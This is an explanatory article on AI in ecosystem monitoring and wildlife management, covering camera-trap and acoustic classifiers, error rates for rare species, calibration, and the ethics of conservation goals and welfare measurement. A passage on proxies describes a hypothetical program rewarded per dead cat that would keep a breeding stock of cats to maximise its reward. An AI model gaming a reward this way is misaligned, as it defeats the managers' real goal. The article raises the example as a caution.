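# Using AI to monitor ecosystems and plan interventions in nature: safety and reliability

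## From sensor to action: what is delegated in an ecological decision

Ecologists and wildlife managers now use artificial intelligence (AI) at most stages of their work. Nearly all of it is machine learning, which is software that people train on examples, such as photographs already labelled with a species name, so that it can label new ones. It is most often used to sort the output of sound recorders and camera traps (cameras that take a picture when something warm moves past), which produce far more material than people can review. Other programs predict where a species lives, how fast a forest will shrink or which land is worth protecting, and a few control a siren, a light or a dose of poison.

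The harm a mistake can do depends on which steps of a decision the software handles and who reviews its output before anyone acts on it. An intervention is a deliberate change to an ecosystem or its animals, such as removing a predator, vaccinating, fencing or reintroducing a species. It comes near the end of a chain of steps, and an error at any earlier step can affect the animals.

### The chain

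On an imaginary island, feral cats eat the chicks of a burrowing seabird. The managers first set a goal, such as more breeding pairs in ten years and perhaps as little suffering for the cats as possible. Sensors collect the raw records, and identification labels each photograph "cat" or "petrel". A population estimate uses those labels to work out the number of cats, which differs from the number of cat photographs because one cat may pass the same camera every night. A forecast gives the likely fate of the birds if the managers trap cats, build fences or do nothing. The next steps are choosing an option and carrying it out. Finally, somebody goes back to count the birds and look for anything else that changed.

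Uncertainty tends to get lost as estimates pass from one step to the next. A forecaster who receives "40 cats" will plan differently from one who receives "somewhere between 15 and 90". Tasks that look alike can also differ a good deal in difficulty. In Global Times' *AI helps track tigers, gibbons and elephants to turn sightings into protection*, a manager at the firm that supports the monitoring system at Northeast China Tiger and Leopard National Park said the software identifies the species correctly more than 90% of the time and, for some species, the individual correctly more than 80% of the time. A tiger count that relies on telling individuals apart depends on the lower figure. Both figures come from the supplier, and researchers still review uncertain matches.

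The check links the end of the chain back to its beginning. Managers called this loop adaptive management long before they had neural networks. It means managing in repeated steps, so that the results of each action improve the next decision. The US Department of the Interior's *Adaptive Management Implementation Policy* (2023) divides it into decision making (stating the problem and objectives, listing alternatives, modelling their consequences and weighing trade-offs), action, monitoring, and learning, in which managers compare the results with what they wanted and adjust. Williams and Brown (2018) add a slower outer loop, in which institutions periodically reconsider the objectives themselves. In adaptive management, a classifier speeds up monitoring and a predictive model helps managers model consequences. The Department also lists five situations where adaptive management may not fit: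 managers cannot revisit the decision, monitoring yields nothing useful, the parties disagree irresolvably about objectives, the agency has little control over the outcome, or learning by doing is too risky. Better sensors can help with the monitoring problem but do little for the other four.

### Four levels of delegation

The level of delegation is how much of a decision the machine makes. Other fields grade autonomy in a similar way. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) summarises the levels for self-driving cars as depending on how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the advanced driving tasks and how closely a person oversees the system. Four levels are enough for ecological decisions: reporting, forecasting, recommending and acting.

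A reporting system outputs a statement about what a sensor recorded. In West Arnhem, in northern Australia, the Indigenous organisation Warddeken Land Management runs camera traps and passes the images through MegaDetector, a program that finds animals, people and vehicles in photographs but doesn't name the species. According to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial se incorpora al monitoreo de fauna* (2026), this cut the photographs needing human review from 925,088 to 172,290, and the processing period from six months to two. The rangers' average time on the task fell by much less, from 52.6 hours a fortnight to 41.8, presumably because empty photographs take only a moment to dismiss. Rangers and landowners still check and validate the data, but the program now selects which photographs people review. Any animal in the roughly 750,000 it filters out is lost unless somebody samples the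 rejects. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026) describes a more serious problem with devices that analyse recordings in the field and discard the rest, since nobody can later check the discarded data.

Alerts are also reports, but faster ones. A camera system in an elephant-conflict area of West Bengal detected 266 elephant events near villages and sent alerts in about 42 seconds on average, Financial Express reported, and people decided what to do next. The South African RhinoWatch collar, which reserves have put on nearly 2,000 animals, grades abnormal behaviour as grey, amber or red. After a red alert, a drone with a thermal camera typically goes up before a response team commits, according to iAfrica's *South African AI Collars Now on 2,000 Animals*.

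Forecasting systems estimate what is likely to happen. One current use is extinction-risk triage, which *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* (Ammar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists among the field's decision-support tools. Many species have no formal assessment. A model estimates how threatened a species is likely to be from its traits, the places where people have recorded it and data on its environment, so that specialists know which species to look at first. The model does not recommend what to do for the species.

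A recommending system ranks the options. The best-established example, an adaptive procedure for regulating duck hunting, uses no neural network. The US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted it in 1995 and still reports on it in *Adaptive Harvest Management 2026 Hunting Season*. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2001) lists the components used for that year's season: an objective, a short list of possible regulations, survey counts, and four rival models of how the mallard population responds to hunting and to its environment. Each model's weight is the current probability that it is the right one. When a new count arrives, the analysts multiply each model's old weight by the probability the model had given to that count, then rescale the four weights so that they sum to one. A model that forecast well therefore gains influence over the next recommendation. An optimisation then finds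 the regulation that best serves the objective, given the weighted models. People still make the decision. The agencies meet to review the state of the birds, and the Service publishes proposed rules for public comment, as its *Adaptive Harvest Management 2017 Hunting Season* explains. Newer programs such as CAPTAIN, which proposes areas to protect, use reinforcement learning for the same sort of task.

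At the acting level, the system acts on an animal without a person reviewing its output first. Vuilliomenet and colleagues describe a system on the Tibetan Plateau that analyses thermal images for bears and triggers deterrents within milliseconds, far too fast for a person to intervene. The Felixer, an Australian device that sprays poison onto animals it classifies as feral cats, also operates at this level, but the consequences are much worse for the animal.

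Reporting is by far the most common of the four in the field. Vuilliomenet and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of field-based systems from 2017 to 2025, and the examples they describe mostly detect, track or alert; the bear deterrent is an exception. Forecasting is common in research. Poo Hernandez, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *The first systematic map of evidence syntheses*, examined 72 reviews of AI in ecology and found that 52 covered classification and 44 prediction. Few systems that recommend are in regular official use, and systems that act seem rarer still. Neither study counted all deployed systems, so this ordering is more reliable than any percentage would be. Poo Hernandez and colleagues also found that only three of the 72 reviews explicitly compared AI methods with conventional statistical or ecological models, so it is unclear how much AI adds even where it is common.

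### Error rates and rare animals

A false positive is a report of a species that is not there, and a false negative is a miss. Three measures follow from these:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that a system finds.
- Specificity is the share of non-target cases that it correctly leaves alone. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of its positive identifications that are correct.

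Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a detection counts. Lowering this threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Ammar and colleagues describe the British Bat Survey, in which volunteers put out recorders and an algorithm called BatDetect2 labels the calls. The survey sets its thresholds to favour sensitivity and relies on experts to filter the results, which suits detections that feed national population trends and play no part in enforcement. A new version of a program can also change the balance. Vuilliomenet and colleagues report 96% precision and 73% recall for MegaDetector version 5, and 92% precision and 85% recall for the compact version 6, which makes version 6 the better choice when missing an animal would be a serious error.

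Percentages like these mislead badly when the target is rare. Suppose a reserve's cameras return 100,000 images, 50 of which show a rare species, and the classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Species in the image | Species not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports it | about 47 | about 1,000 |
| Classifier does not report it | about 3 | about 98,950 |

The classifier makes about 1,047 reports and about 47 of them are right, a precision near 4.5%. In general,

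precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of images that really show the species, here 0.05%. Overall accuracy hides the problem completely. This classifier labels 99% of the images correctly, and a program that never reported the species at all would score 99.95%.

Whether it is acceptable for only 4.5% of reports to be correct depends on how much is delegated. If a person reviews the reports, the system is very useful, because the reviewer looks through about a thousand images instead of a hundred thousand, with three misses. If the reports are counted without review, the species appears about twenty times as common as it is. If each report set off a trap, the trap would catch about 21 wrong animals for every right one.

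Precision is higher when the target is more common. With 5,000 images of the species instead of 50, the same classifier would make 4,750 true reports and 950 false ones, a precision of 83%. A precision figure from one site therefore does not carry over to another where the animal is scarcer, even if the classifier's error rates are the same. A second test can also raise precision. If every report from the original case, with 50 images of the species, had to pass another check with the same error rates, about 45 true and 10 false reports would remain, and precision would rise to about 82%. This is the reason for sending a drone before a ranger team. The calculation assumes that the two tests fail independently, but a second camera may well mistake the same bush for the same animal.

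All of this assumes that error rates stay constant, but they often change because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. Vuilliomenet and colleagues warn that laboratory validation may bear little relation to field conditions, with their changing weather, background noise, dirty sensors and drifting calibration. They found few surveys that reported accuracy over the life of a deployment. This kind of failure can be mistaken for ecological change. If a lens slowly clouds over and recall falls from 95% to 60%, the record shows a species in decline even if its population is stable. Very large training sets reduce the problem but don't remove it. Financial Express reported that even SpeciesNet, which Google trained on 65 million images, did better on Australian photographs after researchers tuned it with local ones.

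### What makes ecological decisions unusual

A spam filter gets thousands of corrections from its users within minutes, but wildlife managers wait a season or a decade to see the results of a decision, and by then the weather has usually affected them. In Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, scientists stress that water on the prairies changes duck numbers from year to year far more than current hunting does. One year's count is therefore weak evidence of whether the hunting rule was a good one. Many reported successes of AI are similarly hard to attribute. In Udanti-Sitanadi Tiger Reserve in India, which has an elephant-alert app, conflict incidents fell from 445 in 2022–23 to 107 in 2024–25. But according to Financial Express, officials credit monitoring, forest management and enforcement together, and those two numbers cannot show what the app contributed.

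Trials are also few. The duck programme has produced one result a year since 1995, about thirty in all, which is a rich record by the standards of wildlife management. An island eradication happens once, often with no comparable untreated island to serve as a control. Machine learning needs many examples, which largely explains why it is strongest at identification, where there are millions of labelled photographs, and has much less to work with at the choosing stage, where there may be only dozens of past cases.

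An ecological intervention can also affect species it didn't target, whereas a spam filter that deletes the wrong message leaves the other messages unchanged. If managers remove the cats from an island, the rats that the cats used to eat may multiply and take birds' eggs. A classifier's test score measures how well it identifies animals in pictures, not the effects of acting on those identifications. Some of those effects are permanent. Managers can take down a fence, but they can't bring a poisoned animal back to life, and an introduced species may be impossible to remove once it has settled in. The Department of the Interior's first exception describes these decisions, which nobody can revisit.

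A person whom a bank's algorithm wrongly refuses a loan can object, which alerts the bank to its error, but an animal that a device wrongly poisons leaves at most a carcass, which may never be found. At the acting level, false positives therefore go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. People disagree about how much these errors matter. A conservationist concerned with populations may accept some losses in a common non-target species, while someone who holds that each animal's welfare matters will want every loss counted. Monitoring systems also record people, who can complain only if they know about the cameras. The West Bengal cameras recorded more than 33,000 detections of humans on the elephants' routes, against 266 elephant events.

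### What a panel of experts expected

*The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* (Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of what conservation scientists hope for from AI. It reports a horizon scan, a structured exercise for spotting developments early. The 27 panellists, who also wrote the paper, were 18 conservation scientists and nine computer scientists and AI specialists. Each submitted two to eight ideas, 104 in total. The panellists privately gave every idea a single score that combined its likely impact and its chance of coming true. The organisers converted the scores to ranks and kept the best 30 ideas, which became 28 after they combined near-duplicates. Workshop participants then discussed each idea for ten minutes and ranked them again. A tie brought the final list to 21 ideas instead of 20.

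Much of the list concerns better observation. The panel expected software to recognise individual animals by sight and by voice, find undescribed species in photographs and museum drawers, detect whales through seabed telecommunication cables, monitor fishing boats for drowned seabirds and track the wildlife trade online. Another large group concerns predicting where species live, where farmland will expand, which species face extinction and when elephants and villagers will clash. This group includes "digital twins", models of an ecosystem that learn continuously from its data and on which managers could test an intervention before trying it in the field. Several ideas use language models to search and summarise research, including work in languages other than English. Only two of the 21 ideas mainly produce recommendations, one by ranking places to restore and the other by using language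 models as conservation advisers, and none would have a machine carry out the action.

Reynolds and colleagues also warn that money and leadership could shift from fieldwork, which already struggles for funds, to wealthy institutions that do AI work. Field skills could decline, including those needed to produce training data. They describe a risk of "AI colonialism", in which data would flow from the Global South to data centres in the North, and instructions about land would flow back. Enforcement could become more militarised, with distant computers flagging infractions and nobody considering local circumstances. Biased outputs could contaminate the training of later models, to the detriment of little-studied species. The group also worries about energy use, expense and deliberate misuse. Poachers could exploit tracking tools, governments could use them to watch people, and companies could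 doctor satellite data to sell more biodiversity credits. South Africa's 2026 horizon scan has since listed AI among its top ten emerging biodiversity issues, iAfrica reported, and it also includes a warning that taxonomic expertise might decline.

The exercise has limits as a forecast, some of which the panel acknowledged. The organisers recruited members largely through their own professional networks, and a different group might have produced a different list. The panel was asked how AI could help, so it ranked the benefits in two rounds, while the harms came out of a discussion and were not ranked. It is therefore unclear whether the panel thought the loss of field skills was more likely, or more serious, than poisoned satellite data. The harms are also mostly to people, institutions and data. They do not include a machine hurting an animal it has misidentified as another species, which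 is perhaps natural because no machine acts in any of the listed ideas.

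## Setting the goal: whose interests count and how to measure them

The panel in that horizon scan didn't have to settle what conservation is for, or whether a cat killed by mistake counts as a loss. Managers can leave such questions half-answered and judge each case as it comes. But once a program makes the choices, somebody has to answer these questions numerically in advance.

Such a program is an optimiser, which searches a set of options for the one with the highest score, so whoever defines the score decides whose interests count. Suppose that on the island with the cats and the petrels, the score is the number of breeding pairs in ten years' time, minus the cost of achieving it. Two poisons that kill equally many cats at the same price then score the same, even if one takes minutes to kill and the other takes days. The cats' suffering isn't part of the score, so it can't affect the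 result.

### Four goals and where they conflict

The traditional goal of conservation is to protect species and ecosystems. *Individuals Matter* traces this goal to the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who wrote in 1949 that an action is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic ...". On this view, an animal matters mainly as part of a larger whole, and a cull that saves a species can be justified.

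A second goal is sustainable use, which means taking animals at a rate that can continue. The duck-hunting procedure works towards it. *Consequences Matter* (Johnson, Adams and colleagues, 2019) points out that where wildlife threatens people's livelihoods or lives, its usefulness may be the only workable basis for local support, at least in the short term.

Animal-rights views hold that an individual animal is not a means to someone else's end, even the survival of a species, and that this creates a presumption against interfering with it. *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* applies this view to conservation, arguing that conservationists still readily treat animals as means. Rights are only one strand of compassionate conservation, a movement that gives priority to individual wild animals. *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist* describes another,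 virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character and intentions of the person who acts, not by its results.

Concern for individual welfare can instead favour more interference. If what matters is how well life goes for each animal, parasites and hunger are problems whether or not people caused them. Browning and Veit (2023) write in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* that earlier philosophers such as Tom Regan and Peter Singer mostly opposed intervention, while a newer group, including Oscar Horta, argues that people have a duty to intervene where they can.

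When Johnson and colleagues wrote about Gough Island in the South Atlantic, mice that people had introduced were killing nearly two million seabird chicks there a year and had brought some species found nowhere else close to extinction. Someone whose goal is to protect species would kill the mice, but a strict rights theorist would refuse. Someone concerned with welfare would have to compare the mice's suffering in one eradication with the chicks' suffering, which observers think is often severe, every year from then on.

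Johnson and colleagues want conservationists to judge actions by their results, including the results of doing nothing. They note that thousands of feral horses starved in Australia after people failed to cull them. One objection is that this reasoning could excuse anything if the benefit were large enough. They answer that the law and other constraints set limits in practice. That is a fair answer for people, but a program is bound only by the limits that somebody writes into it. Forecasts of harm can also be badly wrong. In one scenario they cite, farmers brought in guard dogs as an alternative to killing predators, and the dogs and farmers together then killed more animals of some predator species than before.

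The two camps are closer than they seem. Both reject killing that has no clear objective or no realistic chance of success. Some leading compassionate conservationists have also denied that the individual always comes before the species. But the researcher who led the paper that Johnson and colleagues criticize finds all killing for conservation unacceptable.

Rights are hard to express as a score. If the program subtracts ten points for each death, enough extra petrels will always outweigh it, and a rights theorist rejects that trade. A constraint is closer to the idea of rights. The program removes every option that involves deliberate killing and ranks the rest. Accidental deaths are still a problem, because almost any action carries a small risk of killing something, and a ban on all risk would rule out almost every option.

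### How scientists measure welfare

Scientists usually use "welfare" to mean an animal's mental experiences, and they call an animal sentient if it can have pleasant and unpleasant ones. Nobody can observe those experiences directly, so anyone measuring welfare has to infer them from other evidence.

A common framework for the inference is the Five Domains model. Observers assess an animal's nutrition, environment, health and behaviour, then cautiously infer the fifth domain, its mental state. *A Ten-Stage Protocol for Assessing the Welfare of Individual Non-Captive Wild Animals* (Harvey, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) adapts the model to free-roaming horses. At the time, nobody had published a method for assessing free-roaming wild animals in their everyday lives. The protocol separates signs of how a horse is doing now, such as its body condition, from warnings of future trouble, such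 as poor forage, and attaches a confidence score to each grade. Some inferences about feelings are fairly reliable. A thin horse is probably hungry, and a horse that rolls, kicks at its belly and won't eat probably has abdominal pain.

Researchers can measure the stress hormone cortisol in droppings without catching the animal, but it is a less objective measure of welfare than it seems. Harvey and colleagues explain that cortisol rises with excitement as well as with fear or pain, varies with sex, time of day and breeding condition, and may stay low when an animal feels bad. It also has functions unrelated to feelings. *Welfare and physiology*, from Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation that promotes the study of wild animals' welfare, gives the example of correcting low blood sugar, which the body can do without any emotion. A high reading could therefore come from an animal that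 is terrified, courting or has missed a meal.

Different measures of stress can also give conflicting results. In *Measuring Animal Welfare within a Reintroduction*, Gelling, Johnson and colleagues (2012) compared ten measures in water voles they were returning to the Upper Thames. In captive-bred voles, stress hormone levels, hydration and body condition all differed before and after release. In comparisons after release, only body condition and one test of immune function showed a significant difference. *Laissez-Faire Stallions?*, a study of feral horses, notes that stressed behaviour sometimes increases while stress hormone levels stay the same or even fall.

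Wild Animal Initiative proposes three steps for validating a physiological marker. Researchers first state what they assume an animal feels in some situation, for example that a nearby predator is both unpleasant and arousing. They then check that the marker changes in that situation, and finally that it changes in the same way in situations they assume are similar, such as isolation or restraint. These steps are sensible, but a marker of pure arousal would pass both checks, because all of these situations are arousing. Researchers would also have to test pleasant excitement, such as play, and the results would still depend on their initial assumption about what the animal feels.

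Survival is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor guide to welfare. Animals can live for years in chronic discomfort, as Harvey and colleagues point out, so the animals in a growing herd may still be miserable.

### What machines can read

AI is mostly used to detect signs of welfare in animals kept by humans. *Artificial Intelligence's Potential in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Liptovszky and Polla, 2025) reviews programs that detect early lameness in cattle and sheep, and pain from the facial expressions of horses and cats. Nearly all of these programs track an animal's body or movement, and people decide what feeling these signs indicate.

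Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, tried to infer animals' feelings from their calls. They used 3,181 contact calls from cows, sheep, goats, horses, Przewalski's horses, pigs and wild boar. Earlier studies had labelled each call "positive" or "negative" based on the situation (company or isolation, for instance), the animal's behaviour and, in the domestic species, its physiology. The researchers trained a program on some of the calls and tested it on calls from individuals not in the training data. It agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time. Calls labelled positive tended to be shorter and steadier in pitch.

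That figure is less impressive than it looks, because 736 of the 904 test calls were negative and a program that labelled every call negative would have scored 81%. When the program in the study labelled a call positive, it was right 70% of the time. The researchers also left out very intense calls, such as those of distress or fear, to keep arousal from confusing the result. This is good experimental practice, but those are the calls a welfare monitor would most need to catch. Separate programs for each kind of animal scored 99.9% for pigs and only 82.7% for wild boar, even though the two belong to the same species, so results from farmed animals may not hold for wild ones.

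Errors can also depend on the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Liptovszky and Polla tried an off-the-shelf classifier on meerkats at Perth Zoo, and it detected them only when they stood upright in their typical sentry pose. A sick meerkat lying down would have been missing from the data. MegaDetector, which is designed to detect animals in general, found them in either posture.

Body condition is probably the most usable indicator for machines to measure in the wild. Researchers already estimate the length and condition of whales from drone video. Wild Animal Initiative's *AI is learning to talk to wild animals* (2025) describes a proposal to listen for signs of distress across whole landscapes, but analysts still use landscape recordings mostly to detect species. *Harnessing the gut microbiome* warns that scales for reading pain in animals' faces come from clinics, laboratories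 and farms and are hard to transfer to the wild. Beaulieu's *Capturing wild animal welfare* (2024) observes that most research on animals' feelings still concerns animals under human management.

### Fish, insects and the newly hatched

We know least about the welfare of the most numerous animals. Hecht (2021), in *The importance of considering age when quantifying wild animals' welfare*, compiled life expectancies for 152 wild populations, of which 16 were fish and none were insects. Liptovszky and Polla summarise a review of 19 studies of welfare technology in zoos, in which nearly 90% of the work was on mammals. Cameras can now track the postures of flies and bees in a laboratory, but nobody has established what a fly's postures indicate about its welfare, or whether a fly has welfare at all.

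According to Wild Animal Initiative, invertebrates have most of the neurotransmitters that produce feelings in vertebrates, and these chemicals appear to play a similar role in both groups. This is some evidence that invertebrates are sentient, though far from proof. Browning and Veit note that the age at which sentience begins may also vary by species, from before hatching to months after birth, and that larvae with undeveloped nervous systems may feel little. They also suggest, while admitting that this is speculative, that if early death is mostly bad luck, a capacity to suffer would use resources but do a hatchling little good, so hatchlings may not have evolved it.

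One way to handle uncertainty about sentience is to multiply each animal's welfare by the probability that it is sentient. An animal with a 10% chance of being fully sentient then gets the same weight as one that certainly feels a tenth as much. But in the first case, the animals probably feel nothing, with a 10% chance that they are suffering terribly, and a cautious manager may want to give that chance extra weight.

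### One population, several verdicts

In a hypothetical population, 1,000 adults have 5,000 young. Within a month, 4,000 of the young die, and the other 1,000 grow up to replace their parents. A manager considers a contraceptive that would cut births to 2,000. With less competition, 900 of the young would survive and 1,100 would die in the first month. *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception* supports the direction of this effect, citing evidence that fewer births can improve survival and that the young seem to benefit most.

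Let a full life be worth +10, and assume that the contraceptive does nothing else to the adults. Hecht's "welfare expectancy" gives the average for an animal at birth. The formula is

W₀ = Σ dₓwₓ,

where dₓ is the probability of dying at age x and wₓ is the total welfare in a life of that length. If v is the value of a short life, welfare expectancy is 0.8v + 0.2 × 10 without the contraceptive and 0.55v + 0.45 × 10 with it. The total is the expectancy multiplied by the number of births.

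| Value of one short life (v) | Total welfare, before → after | Average per birth, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 12,000 → 9,550 | 2.40 → 4.78 |
| 0 | 10,000 → 9,000 | 2.00 → 4.50 |
| −1 | 6,000 → 7,900 | 1.20 → 3.95 |
| −3 | −2,000 → 5,700 | −0.40 → 2.85 |

A manager who wants as many adults as possible rejects the contraceptive because it leaves 900 instead of 1,000. One who wants the highest average welfare per birth accepts it in every row of the table. But if the average covers only the animals that grow up, which are the ones a camera is likely to record, it is 10 with or without the contraceptive, and the intervention appears to do nothing. The effect on total welfare depends on v. The contraceptive prevents 2,900 short lives and 100 full ones, so it raises the total only if 29 short lives are together bad enough to cancel one full life. Someone with a strict presumption against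 interference would object to dosing the animals regardless of these results.

Nobody knows v. Horta and others think that most short lives are nearly all suffering. Browning and Veit doubt this, arguing that even a hatchling may eat and explore, that a predator may kill it quickly, and that shock may dull the pain. Yew-Kwang Ng's well-known economic model, once corrected, does not settle the question. The original version seemed to prove that suffering must dominate in nature, but Ng and a co-author later found a mathematical error in it.

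Browning and Veit also argue that long lives can outweigh a vast number of short ones. In their example, a cod lays two million eggs and a tenth of them hatch. Each larva has a tenth of an adult's sentience and suffers extremely for ten seconds, while two fish live for 16 years in a state barely better than neutral. They conclude that pleasure outweighs suffering more than eightfold, but their inputs give a factor of about five. The result is also fragile, because suffering would outweigh pleasure if each larva suffered for a minute instead of ten seconds.

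The calculation also assumes that a life's value depends on the feelings in it and how long they last. *Framework for integrating animal welfare into life cycle sustainability assessment*, which deals with farm animals, offers two measures. One counts only time spent suffering. The other also counts years of life lost to early death, so even a painless death at one month is a great loss.

Real programmes face similar choices. For some threatened turtles, Hecht explains, protecting older animals does more for reproduction than rearing hatchlings in safety until they are bigger. But rearing hatchlings may do more for welfare, because every turtle goes through early life and few survive to old age. The population size that maximises total welfare also depends on how crowding harms animals. In the hypothetical curves of Wild Animal Initiative's *Optimal population density*, total welfare peaks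 at 75% or 81% of the largest sustainable population if the harm comes late or builds steadily as numbers rise, but at the maximum if most of the harm comes while numbers are still low.

Each of these goals, taken to its extreme, leads to outcomes few people want. O'Brien's *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* shows that maximising total welfare favours a huge population of animals with lives barely worth living over a smaller population of happier humans. An optimiser maximising average welfare could raise it by removing the unhappiest animals. If most wild animals have bad lives, even clearing a forest can seem humane. Browning and Veit reject that response, arguing that reducing animals' suffering does more good than removing the animals.

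### When the number comes apart from the goal

Managers can rarely measure their real goal in time to act on the result, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually rises and falls with the goal. An optimiser searches for the actions that raise the proxy most, even if they do nothing for the goal.

Australia's campaign against feral cats went wrong in this way without any AI. Cats helped drive many of the country's native mammals to extinction, and in 2015 the government set a target of killing 2 million cats by 2020. Doherty, Driscoll and colleagues (2019) object in *Conservation or politics?* that there was no reliable estimate of the cat population, that kills are very hard to count, and above all that nobody had tied the target to the recovery of threatened species. The government reported that it had beaten its first-year target of 150,000. According to The Conversation's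 *Feral cat cull*, that claim rested on an estimate of 211,500 dead cats, with a lower bound of about 135,500. Farmers and hunters had shot around three quarters of them, and it was unclear whether they had done so near threatened species. The same strategy included clearing cats from five islands and building ten fenced refuges, which would add little to the number killed but do much more for some native animals.

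A program rewarded for each dead cat would have made this worse. It would send shooters to places where cats are plentiful and close to a road, rather than to the remote desert. Over a long enough period, it would get the most reward by keeping a healthy breeding stock of cats, which amounts to the duck hunters' objective. Extinction-risk categories can fail as a reward in similar ways.

A welfare proxy would be no safer. A program rewarded for lowering average cortisol in droppings could succeed by removing animals in breeding condition. It would also almost entirely miss the young that die in their first month, since they leave few droppings. Using several measures helps, particularly if managers keep one out of the reward and check it themselves. The best check on a cat cull is still whether the native species recover, but recovery takes years and depends on the weather, which is why people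 use body counts.

### Which harms to wild animals count

A number can also be wrong because it leaves out a harm nobody thought of. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) found only five AI ethics papers that argued for including animals. Their examples ranged from animal experiments that inspire neural networks to factory farming and the way self-driving cars swerve around animals. Ghose, Tse and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Friendly AI*, still thought the field had not fully recognised how much AI will affect animals.

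Simon Coghlan and Christine Parker's more systematic account, *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* (2023), sorts harms by how they come about. People may use AI to harm animals on purpose, in ways that society either condemns or accepts. They may also harm animals unintentionally, either directly or indirectly, or fail to use AI where it would have helped them.

The framework's category of deliberate harms applies easily to wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative worries about poachers who use decoded calls to find their prey, and about trawlers that lure fish into nets. Poisoning a cat with a Felixer is also a deliberate harm, of the accepted kind. The framework counts the cat's death as a harm, but conservationists and rights theorists will still disagree about whether it was justified. If the device poisons a native animal by mistake, the harm is unintentional and direct.

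Indirect harms are much harder to trace in the wild than on a farm, where people can inspect the animals. Culling cats may save chicks but also let rats multiply, so the harm and the benefit fall on different animals, most of which nobody ever sees. Forgone benefits count as a wrong only if people owe wild animals help, so someone who thinks people should leave wild animals alone would see nothing wrong in failing to treat a parasite.

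Managers care about some outcomes that involve no harm to any individual. A species can die out while its last members live comfortably. The contraceptive in the example prevents 3,000 births, which changes total welfare even though the animals that would have been born never exist to be harmed or helped.

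## Identifying animals from images and sound, and testing the identifier locally

Whichever goal managers choose, they need to know which animals are present, and for many species they now start with a photograph or sound recording that a program has labelled. Because of distribution shift, managers can't tell from a published score how well a program will work at their own sites, so they have to test it there.

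### From the trigger to a species name

Most camera traps have a passive infrared sensor, which responds when something warmer or cooler than its surroundings moves past. The camera then takes a burst of pictures over a few seconds. In *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, a review of 201 studies of AI for camera traps, Alsini (2026) notes that reptiles and amphibians can pass unrecorded because their skin is often close to the temperature of the background.

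The next step is to detect animals. SpeciesNet, Google's open-source species classifier, works with MegaDetector, which draws a box around each animal it finds and scores the box. The classifier then processes the part of the picture inside the box, or the whole picture if there is no box, and scores every label on a fixed list, which includes "blank". A frame counts as empty if neither the detector nor the classifier finds strong evidence of an animal. A location filter removes species that don't live in the country where the camera stood. If no remaining species scores high enough, the program uses a broader label, such as the genus, family or order. Finally, a person reviews some or all of the results.

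Sharma and Zhao (2026), in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, ran 13 photographs from Queensland through these steps, all from records of feral pigs or cats. SpeciesNet labelled eight as wild boar, gave four a broader label and labelled one as blank. For one of the four, the top-scoring species was the large-antlered muntjac, a deer from Southeast Asia, with a score of 0.21. The final label was only "artiodactyla order", the group that contains both deer and pigs, which is correct for a pig but too broad to be much use for counting pigs. Their published script does not specify that the photographs come from Australia, which the location filter requires. However, the filter may remove the correct label when an animal has escaped or been newly introduced, and these are the animals biosecurity officers most want to hear about.

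### From a recording to a detection

An acoustic recorder usually runs on a schedule rather than waiting for a trigger. Software cuts the sound into short segments and turns each one into a spectrogram, a picture with time along the bottom, pitch up the side and loudness shown as brightness. An image classifier then scores each segment, and a score above the threshold counts as a call.

In *Automated Detection of Gibbon Calls From Passive Acoustic Monitoring Data*, researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet50, to find gibbons this way. On test recordings of crested gibbons from Jahoo in Cambodia, a threshold of 0.10 gave a precision of 75% and a recall of 84%, which means the network found 84 of every 100 calls and added 28 false positives. At 0.90, precision rose to 97% and recall fell to 60%, with about two false positives for every 100 calls in the recordings. The same type of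 network did somewhat worse on grey gibbons in Malaysia, finding only about half the calls at the 0.90 threshold.

### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the network's raw output zᵢ for each label into a positive score:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The formula doesn't guarantee that 93 out of 100 labels with a score of 0.93 are correct, even though the scores look like probabilities because they sum to one. An animal whose species isn't on the list also gets scores that sum to one, and the highest can be very high. Sharma and Zhao suggest treating scores above 0.9 as probably reliable and scores below 0.6 with caution. This is a sensible rough guide, but they don't report testing these limits.

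The missing step is calibration, which replaces the raw score with the share of labels that are correct in each score band. To find that share, an expert checks the labels on a sample of images or sounds grouped by score. The table does a rough version of this with the gibbon results. Its middle column is calculated from the precision and recall at three thresholds. The last column assumes a site where calls are ten times rarer and the background triggers just as many false positives.

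| Score | Share correct in the Cambodian test | Share correct if calls were ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.40 | about 32% | about 5% |
| 0.40 to 0.90 | about 67% | about 17% |
| above 0.90 | about 97% | about 76% |

The raw scores happen to be fairly accurate for the Cambodian recordings. They would be badly wrong at the second site, for the same reason that precision falls when a target is rare. A project therefore has to calibrate the scores with recordings from its own sites.

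### SpeciesNet's published scores and what happened locally

*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) gives Google's own figures for SpeciesNet. Its developers trained it on more than 65 million images, and it has 2,498 categories. In a test on camera-trap projects kept out of training, it found 99.4% of the images that contained animals. It gave a species-level label 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those labels were correct. Out of 1,000 animals, roughly 784 would get the right species name, 46 a wrong one, and 170 a broader label or none.

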